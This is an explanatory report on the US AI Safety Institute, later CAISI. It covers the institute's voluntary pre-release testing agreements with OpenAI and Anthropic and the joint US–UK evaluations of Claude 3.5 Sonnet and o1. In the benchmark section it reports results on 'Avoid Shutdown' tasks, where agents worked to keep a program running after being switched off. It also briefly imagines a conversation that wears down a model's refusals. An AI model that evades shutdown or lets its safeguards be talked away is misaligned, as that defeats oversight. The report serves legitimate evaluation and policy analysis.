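# The US AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements and its renaming as CAISI

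## How the United States set up a testing institute without regulatory power, 2023–2024

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak defences against misuse. The Department of Commerce announced it in November 2023 and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, that let it examine their models before release. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Under all three names it has depended on developers' consent, because it has no power to demand a model or stop a release.

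The institute's main concern is frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in mid-2023 but would not count as one now. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a tester might give the model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. Pre-deployment testing is testing before public release. If a tester finds a week before launch that a simple rewording gets the virus instructions out of the model, the developer can repair the filter before the public has a chance to find the same trick.

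Government testers get access to an unreleased model by agreement, and some kinds of agreement are more binding than others. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of intended cooperation, which a court will not normally enforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the August 2024 documents as MoUs. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is firmer because it is a contract, authorized by federal statute, between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Under a CRADA, a company might lend a laboratory machines and engineers for a joint project, and the contract would settle in advance who owns any resulting invention.

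### An agency that measures

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. In a description of itself, NIST says that cash machines, atomic clocks and mammograms all rely in some way on its measurements and standards, and calls itself a "non-regulatory" agency. *NIST*, an introductory article by the engineers' association IEEE, explains that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards.

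The institute had no regulatory power because a federal agency can bind private companies only where Congress has passed a law that lets it, and Congress gave NIST, the institute's parent agency, the work of measuring and of coordinating technical standards. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* notes that NIST guides other federal agencies on the use of voluntary standards but has no control over what they do with them. Some NIST standards do bind federal agencies, because separate statutes require the agencies to comply. IEEE's *Nist Standards* explains that states and companies mostly adopt NIST standards by choice, for their technical authority and because conforming is useful. NIST's main document on AI before the institute existed, the AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary, and developers that ignore it don't have to explain why to NIST.

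### The commitments of July 2023

Federal policy on frontier models began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had made such commitments on AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023).

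The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments. The first is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outsiders, and to examine whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, control physical systems, or copy itself. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and to publish a report with every significant new release covering the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such reports as "system cards".

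The promises were narrower than they first appear. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any yet released, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 was excluded. The text mentions outside testing by independent experts and "information sharing" with governments, but it does not promise any government body access to an unreleased model. Companies had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly, which they would judge for themselves. There was no penalty for breaking a promise. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they meant to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

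### What Executive Order 14110 required and what it only encouraged

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers Congress has already granted. Much of the order's chapter on safety therefore assigned tasks to agencies. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and draw up procedures that would "enable" developers to red-team their own models. Developers were not required to use any of this work.

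Under Section 4.2, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce had to *require* reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This term overlaps with "frontier model", but the order defines it separately as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, useful in a wide range of contexts, and able (or easily modified to be able) to perform tasks that seriously threaten security. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from this definition.

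Danger of that kind is hard to establish before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a proxy until Commerce could define something better. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days.

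A company above the reporting threshold had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected them, who held the model weights and how securely, and the results of red-team tests and what it had done in response. For developers, the binding requirement was to report. The section did not require them to admit government testers or to wait for an answer before releasing a model. Drawing on emergency economic powers, the order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

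Companies had no such duty to take part in the institute's testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys the defence industry, would receive the reports and could require companies to provide them. NIST, in the same department, would run the tests but could only ask companies to participate.

### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

The order based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Critics thought the order stretched the Act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts their argument that the Act exists to secure critical materials for a present need, while the order used it to prevent dangers that had not yet arisen.

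Bullock (2024) gave the main reply in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather any information needed to administer the Act, and Congress has widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes unrelated to weapons production, such as keeping natural gas flowing to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock conceded that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, and that reporting without an end date was new.

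Bullock's reading seems stronger when it comes to collecting information, because that is what the section is about. The objection would carry more weight if the government tried to use the Act to restrict a model. No court decided this question, because nobody sued while the order was in force.

The bureau began with a survey. On January 26, 2024, it sent mandatory questions to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11, 2024, in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed to make the exercise permanent. The procedure would have run as follows:

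- Each quarter, a company would e-mail the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same went for acquiring a large cluster.
- The bureau would reply with questions on the topics in the order and on anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
- Follow-up questions would fall due in seven days, and the company would have to complete an incomplete answer within fourteen.
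- A company with nothing new to report would confirm as much for seven quarters in a row, and could then stop.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the 10²⁶ line was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. Even this compulsory half of the policy would have informed officials but not the public, because the Act forbids publishing companies' answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence.

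The proposed reporting rule would still have been enforceable, unlike the voluntary commitments. Bullock pointed out that those commitments let companies decide what to share and when, while the rule carried possible civil and criminal penalties and let the government choose the questions. The developers did not oppose the rule in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly and for more time to answer, and OpenAI wanted standardised questions limited to national security. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect soon, unless the next administration dropped it.

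The proposal had not been finalized as of November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. President Donald Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. As far as the public record shows, the government obtained information by compulsion only through the January 2024 survey.

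### The institute takes shape

Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. She was at Bletchley Park, England, where the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety. Sandle and Shepardson (2023), in *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, reported for Reuters that the institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of "frontier" models, and that Raimondo told the academics and industry people in her audience that she would call on many of them.

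The Department of Commerce (2023) said in its press release that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. It would "support the responsibilities" that the order had given to the department. The press release did not list licensing models or approving them for release among the institute's tasks.

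The next day NIST invited outside organisations to join a consortium on AI safety. It had good reason to seek outside help, since most of the people who knew how to build or attack frontier models worked elsewhere. The department had also said from the start that it would draw on universities, industry and civil society. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records that Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* dates the institute's launch to February 2024, three months after the announcement.

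In March 2024, Congress passed a $460 billion package of spending bills that included money for the institute. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-of-Its-Kind Funding* gave the sum as "up to $10 million", which Schumer called a down payment. The funding had support in both parties, and Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* quotes two Democrats and two Republicans who had lobbied for it. For the following year, NIST requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged Congress to meet the request in full.

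An appropriation funds an office for a time without setting its duties or powers or guaranteeing that it will continue, and Congress had passed no law that did these things for the institute. The executive branch set the institute's mission and could change it without asking Congress. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that NIST's risk framework outlived Order 14110 because it was a standard and not a rule. Testing by consent may similarly leave a hostile administration less to repeal, though it also places fewer obligations on reluctant companies.

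The institute's first formal partner was its British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed an MoU between the two institutes on April 1, 2024. The two countries had founded their institutes in the same month and announced then that they would work together. Under the MoU, which took effect immediately, they would develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange staff, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024), mentions one concrete plan, a joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a modest but practical start, since it did not depend on a company granting early access.

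In May 2024 Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute and announced a plan for a global network of similar institutes. By then the institute had set up a presence in the San Francisco area, close to the companies whose models it hoped to test. On July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order, it released its first draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing the risks of their models. Developers did not have to follow the guidance, and the institute still had no written agreement with any of them.

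## The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On August 29, 2024, a month after the institute released its draft guidance, NIST announced the institute's first written agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed an MoU giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. Institute staff and company researchers would also jointly study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to each company.

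The agreements gave the government access to unreleased models, which the July 2023 commitments had not promised. Sixteen companies had made those commitments by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, but the announcement covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Microsoft followed in May 2026, along with xAI, as CIO Dive reported.

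Access after release matters too, because developers keep changing their products. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in *Safety first?* (2024) that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. A pre-launch test may therefore reveal little about the version people use six months later.

### The terms NIST kept back

NIST did not publish the agreements themselves. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the reason was "commercial sensitivities". That could justify blacking out a launch date or a description of a company's security, but it is harder to see what trade secret a clause on ending the agreement would reveal. The announcement leaves these practical questions open:

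- Which models count as "major"?
- How long do testers get before the launch?
- Do they also get a version without safeguards? If not, they may learn how well the model refuses harmful requests but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.
- Who may publish the results, and can the company object?
- What happens after a bad result?
- How does either side end the agreement?

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, discussed the choice of models a month before the announcement, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she did not want to rely on the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. She said the institute was looking for substantial increases in capability, and that smaller models such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were already showing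 improvements. This was her view of which models deserved attention, and the agreements may define "major" differently.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, later called its agreements with companies "detailed". According to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), they governed how the institute would access a model and when information about the tests would be shared. The texts therefore probably answer some of the questions above, but no public account appears to describe a clause on bad results or on ending an agreement.

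Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the known requests sought records other than the 2024 agreements. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between institute staff and consortium members that contained terms such as "misinformation". The non-profit group Protect Democracy asked several agencies for the text and legal basis of a later review framework in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). In a court filing that September, Protect Democracy (2026) reported that two of the agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury, had not acknowledged the request. The texts of the 2024 agreements do not appear to have become public.

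### Why withholding a model would have broken no law

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the two MoUs as "non-legally binding agreements". MoUs are normally non-binding, but courts look at what the parties intended, not just the document's title, and an MoU can contain some binding clauses, for example on confidentiality. Without the texts, outsiders can't rule out such clauses here.

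If the access clause did bind the companies, a company that withheld a model would have broken a contract, and the government could have tried to enforce the promise in court. The institute still could not have fined the company or stopped the launch.

No statute required developers to offer their models to the institute. The compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110 went to the Bureau of Industry and Security instead. A developer could have answered the bureau's questions truthfully, refused the institute's request for a model and still launched it lawfully.

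A refusal might still have embarrassed a company or soured its relations with officials, as a later British case suggests. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to UK AISI, which also tests by consent. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that British officials feared American laboratories were turning protectionist and that Anthropic had not explained its decision, though TNW had not independently verified the story.

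### One release, step by step

If OpenAI or Anthropic finished training a model in September 2024 and planned to launch it in mid-November, nothing in NIST's announcement would limit the company's choices, though the agreements' unpublished terms might limit some of them.

The company first decides whether a model is "major". A model that writes far better code than its predecessor clearly qualifies. A cheaper version of an existing model with somewhat better chemistry scores is harder to classify, and the company could call it an update and skip the tests. The institute may not know the model exists until the company mentions it.

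A company that offers a model for testing chooses when to do so. Testers given six weeks could find a weakness, wait for a repair and test the repair, but six days would leave time for little beyond automated tests. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that developers would have to fit government testing into their product schedules and needed to know how long the institute would take.

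The company also decides what testers can access. Outside testers usually send prompts and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), while the model stays on the developer's machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that this kind of access doesn't let testers examine the training data. The company could choose whether to also provide a version without safeguards. It could also keep adjusting the model during the tests and release a version the testers never saw.

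Within these limits, the institute chooses its tests. If its staff found, for example, that a long, friendly conversation gradually got the model to stop refusing and help write software that locks a hospital out of its patient records, they would report this to the company and suggest a fix.

The company then decides whether it agrees with the finding, whether to fix the problem, and whether to postpone the launch while its engineers work. Institute staff can argue for a delay but can't order one. If the company thinks its own filters will catch such conversations, it can launch on schedule.

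At launch, the company chooses what to write about the episode in its system card. Haven observed that neither company had to disclose safety problems publicly, though both had made a practice of publishing safety information. Whether the institute could describe the hospital finding over the company's objection depends on terms that no outsider has seen. For further tests to be of much use after the launch, the company would have to maintain the institute's access and tell it about later changes to the model.

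### Why the companies signed

Both companies publicly explained why they made the agreements. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said that the institute's "wide expertise" would help to test the company's models rigorously before they were widely deployed, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024). In a longer statement to FedScoop, he added that the work would make Anthropic better at identifying and reducing risks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Axios that the institute had a critical role in American leadership on responsible AI and that he hoped other countries would build on the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was important to do such testing "at a national level", Nextgov/FCW reported.

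Altman's remark came during a dispute over state regulation. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue them. The state Assembly passed it on August 28, the day before NIST's announcement, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI had opposed the bill and argued that rules for frontier models should be federal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned the bill.

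The timing is weak evidence that the bill caused the agreements, although a federal testing agreement suited OpenAI's argument against a state law. On July 31 Kelly had already said that the institute was in a good position to begin testing "in the months ahead", as Communications Daily reported in *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024). Anthropic also signed, although it had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

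Reich thought the companies had more self-interested reasons for accepting voluntary testing. They could say that they were "not grading our own homework", and a government test might help protect them from liability after a disaster. He had not taken part in the 2023 negotiations and was giving his own understanding of the companies' motives, but his explanation fits an arrangement that required little of them. He also worried that people might take a test by the institute as an official stamp of safety, and said that staff were always "at pains" to explain that they covered a narrow range of risks and certified nothing.

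The government could also offer developers expertise in return. Kelly told her CSIS audience that the institute could draw on defence and intelligence agencies for cyber risks, and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for biological risks. Developers can hire their own hackers and virologists, but they would struggle to match those agencies' knowledge of hostile states.

Britain's experience gave reasons for caution about such promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, relying on press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the pre-release access it had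 requested to their latest models. UK AISI reported that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since the model it tested could have come from the fourth developer.

Haven wrote that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared anything before a launch. FedScoop noted that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and passed the results to the American institute. The August agreements therefore continued something Anthropic had already done, but may have been a bigger change for OpenAI. Even Clark had told Politico in April that early testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement", according to Haven.

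### The criticism and Kelly's defence

Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley who had managed trust and safety work at Meta, published her assessment three weeks after the announcement. She called accountability "the missing link" because NIST had not specified a means of enforcement, a consequence for companies that ignored results, or the kind of finding that would call for action. She still thought the agreements were worth having because they would let the government build its testing ability before such tests became routine.

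In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute had been more critical of Britain's similar arrangements, arguing that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval. That seems too strong, because in the hospital example, a developer that wanted to repair the model would benefit from the finding even if the safety institute had no power over the launch. The objection is stronger when a developer disagrees with the finding or is racing a competitor.

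Some people also doubted whether the institute could do the work. Haven pointed to private salaries approaching $1 million for leading researchers. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, understood that UK AISI had about £50 million a year and dozens of technical staff, whereas Congress had given the American institute up to $10 million. Reich, who thought he was about the fifth person to join, remembered a very small staff and said that one of his main qualifications was that Stanford paid his salary. But the institute's head of safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training models on people's judgments of their answers.

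Kelly had set out the institute's main defence at CSIS before the agreements existed. She said the institute was not a regulator partly because it needed to be nimble with a technology so new and changing so fast. She also argued that developers had good reason to cooperate, because a serious failure could hold back the whole industry. When NIST announced the agreements, she called them "just the start".

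Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, described a similarly cooperative role in a podcast by Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025), *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*. She said that the institute would help companies spot possible risks early, and that no developer wanted the backlash from releasing a dangerous model. Her argument works well for problems that a company can fix easily, but it is less convincing when a repair would take two months and a rival is about to launch, because the delay would hurt the company while much of the harm from a bad release might fall on other people.

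### The national security memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on October 24, 2024, made the institute the government's primary point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Its testing provisions instructed federal agencies and placed no duty on companies.

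He divided the work among the agencies. The institute would lead unclassified tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would build up classified testing of models' cyber abilities. Any agency that tested a model for safety had to send the institute its results within 30 days. Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security would still decide for themselves whether it was suitable.

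The institute also had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It was to share the results with the developers, the president's national security adviser and other agencies. At least once a year, it was to report to the president on what the tests had found, whether the models needed repairs, how well any repairs had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough.

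Under these instructions, the hospital finding in the imagined release would have gone to the national security adviser as well as the company. A call from the White House might persuade a chief executive to delay a launch when a NIST scientist could not. But if the institute or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the White House's instructions required the institute only to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The testing provisions did not require it to publish them.

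The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the memorandum as progress. Its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) also urged the government to move to compulsory requirements, whatever the result of the coming election.

FedScoop noted that the order to test two models came after the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute a realistic way to meet that target, as long as at least one of the companies kept providing models. Reich said that, as far as he knew, no company had left the voluntary agreements by his last day at the institute, January 17, 2025.

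## The joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institute and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024. Two days after the release, President Biden's memorandum told the institute to test at least two frontier models. After Claude, the two institutes jointly tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. They tested it before its release on December 5.

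The two institutes published their technical report on Sonnet on November 19, four weeks after the model's release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and their report on o1 on December 18, about two weeks after its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both companies had already heard the initial findings before launch.

### What the testers had access to

Both reports describe "a limited period of access" without giving dates. If Anthropic opened Sonnet to the institute only after NIST announced the agreements on August 29, the testers had less than eight weeks. They needed some of that time to run each test on practice tasks, read the results for faults, and adjust the prompts and software before running the full set. With o1 they ran the full set twice because some faults remained after the first run. UK AISI wrote that it didn't have time to judge the upper limit of o1's abilities.

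The reports partly answer whether testers would get versions without safeguards, which NIST's August announcement left open. The institute used a "helpful-only" version of the new Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests and that Anthropic has never released. The report mentions this version only as a grader of answers to harmful requests, a task an ordinary model might have refused.

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff wrote workarounds, but US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The version they tested may therefore have been less capable than the public release.

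Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. The American institute mostly used public benchmarks, while UK AISI relied more on private tasks that its staff and outside experts had written. Both tested the models on cyberattacks and on software and AI development. Only the American institute's biology results were published, because UK AISI chose not to release its own "at this time". Only the Sonnet report covers safeguards.

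According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also helped the American institute with the cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber experts read transcripts of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. In July, Elizabeth Kelly had promised developers this kind of expertise.

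### How an agent test works

A language model only produces text, so testers who want to know whether it can break into a computer have to write software that lets it act. The result is called an agent, and it works in a loop:

1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, usually after some reasoning.
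3. The software turns the reply into a command and runs it on a sealed-off virtual computer.
4. It adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model.

The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps.

Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The testers hide a random string of characters, the flag, in a target system, and the agent has to break in and find it. Marking is simple because an agent could hardly guess the string. UK AISI's prompts often contained little more than the target's address.

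The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had assembled from four professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The benchmark records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes for the easiest to nearly 25 hours for the hardest.

On Cybench, o1 scored about 35% on Pass@1, which averages over ten attempts at each task, and 45% on Pass@10, which gives full credit if any of the ten succeeds. An agent that finds the flag in only one of ten attempts earns a tenth of a point on Pass@1 and a full point on Pass@10.

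The difference was larger on a British set of tasks called Avoid Shutdown. The agent had to make sure a program would write a particular value to a file after the agent had been switched off, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. On average, o1 succeeded in 11% of single attempts, but it solved 57% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The upgraded Sonnet's figures were 21% and 71%.

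Which measure is more useful depends on the circumstances of the attack. A criminal attacking a copy of a program on his own computer can see at once whether an attack has worked and keep trying, so Pass@10 reflects his chances fairly well. On a live network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the success rate of a single attempt would matter more.

Tools can change a result as much as repetition can. The institute tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that includes scores from PhD-level human experts. On 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet scored well below the experts without tools, and slightly above them with a programming environment and some standard biology software. The experts had also used outside tools, so the second comparison is fairer. The same software made no clear difference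 to Sonnet's answers on 33 questions about cloning DNA.

For o1, the institute also checked how much the multiple-choice format helped. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, and scores generally fell. Some wrong answers were very close, such as when o1 gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 and the answer key had 379.

UK AISI also had a human tester give Sonnet hints on hacking tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. In one task with three security flaws, Sonnet consistently found two but failed on the third, which involved cryptography, even with further hints.

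### What the models scored

The institutes compared each new model with earlier models, called reference models, on the same tasks. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were its June 2024 predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test used all three. For o1, the testers added the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
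| Cybench (ten attempts) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level (ten attempts) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI cyber tasks, "apprentice" level (ten attempts) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A "technical non-expert" in the British scheme is someone like a software engineer with little or no security training, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security. The scheme's top level is the ability of a well-resourced state. The hardest tasks were two levels below that, and most were at the two levels in the table, so even a score of 100% would only have shown skill at fairly basic hacking.

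MLAgentBench measures how much an agent can improve another AI model, for example one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. The institute set the starting model's score at 0% and the best known human result at 100%. If the starting model identified 60% of the animals correctly and the best human entry 90%, an agent that raised this to 75% would score 50%. Sonnet averaged 57%, so it made a little over half the improvement that the best people had made, on tasks that an agent could finish in a few hours.

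The table shows little evidence that either model was a large advance on the models already available. NIST concluded that o1 was largely on par with the reference models except in cryptography. In biology, o1 seemed about as good as human experts at reading tables in research papers and worse at the other four kinds of question. With tools, it came close to the experts on DNA and protein sequences. It also matched them on cloning when the institute took the model's most frequent answer over 20 runs.

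Some of o1's low scores may come from the faults in the early version. On a British set of tasks in which the agent's tools may be broken, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and its predecessor, o1-preview, in 73%. The testers did not explain the drop, but a model that struggled to call tools at all would be at a disadvantage on these tasks.

The o1 report also contains some errors. Its summary of the cyber results gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, while the detailed section and NIST give 36%. It describes nine MLAgentBench tasks, but the results list only eight, and the published averages match those eight. These errors don't change the overall findings, though they suggest that the testers were working in a hurry.

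### Whether a ten-point lead means anything

The clearest lead for o1 was on Cybench, where it solved 18 of 40 challenges and the best reference models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, solved 14 each. Forty challenges are a small sample of the systems someone might attack, so a different 40 of the same kind could have produced a different result. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how different.

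The first step is to calculate the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. For a solve rate p on n tasks, the o1 report's method amounts to taking the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1). For o1, this is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39, which is about 0.080, or 8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so o1's interval runs from roughly 29% to 61%. The same calculation for the 35% score gives 20% to 50%.

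These intervals overlap heavily. If the models had attempted separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 points, and the interval for o1's lead would run from −12 to +32 points, which would be compatible with o1 being somewhat worse.

But the models attempted the same 40 challenges, so neither could have drawn an easier set, and it makes more sense to look at the challenges on which they differed. US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three that no other model did. Compared with the upgraded Sonnet alone, o1 solved four challenges that Sonnet didn't and missed none that Sonnet solved. If each of those four differences had been equally likely to favour either model, the probability of all four favouring the same one would be one in eight. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty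 before they rule out chance.

The results for single challenges are more informative. On one cryptography puzzle, which took the first human team 42 minutes, o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and no reference model succeeded once, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. On another challenge, o1 succeeded only once. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so o1 might well have solved 17 challenges instead of 18 in a repeat of the test. The evidence supports NIST's narrower claim about cryptography better than it supports a general lead in hacking.

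Sonnet appeared to do worse on the same benchmark, solving 13 challenges (32.5%) against 14 (35%). The deficit disappeared when the testers ran Sonnet again for the o1 report, with slightly different agent software, and it solved 14.

The standard errors also leave out the effect of the agent software, as the o1 report acknowledges. Between the two reports, the institute changed the limits on time and messages in MLAgentBench and doubled the number of attempts. The June version of Sonnet had not changed, but its average score fell from 46% in the first report's detailed results to 30% in the second. In the Sonnet tests, the testers tuned the agent software mainly to the two Anthropic models so as not to underestimate how much more capable the new one was. This may have made Sonnet look too strong in comparison with OpenAI's models.

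Other choices probably made the scores too low. The testers spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, and a determined user could spend more. On Cybench, o1 was still solving new challenges with additional messages after the other models had mostly levelled off, so a limit above 100 messages might have raised its score. Scores on public challenges could instead be too high, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. UK AISI found that Sonnet did slightly worse on private tasks than on public ones, but there were too few tasks to tell whether this was the reason.

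### The scores beside the results of 2026

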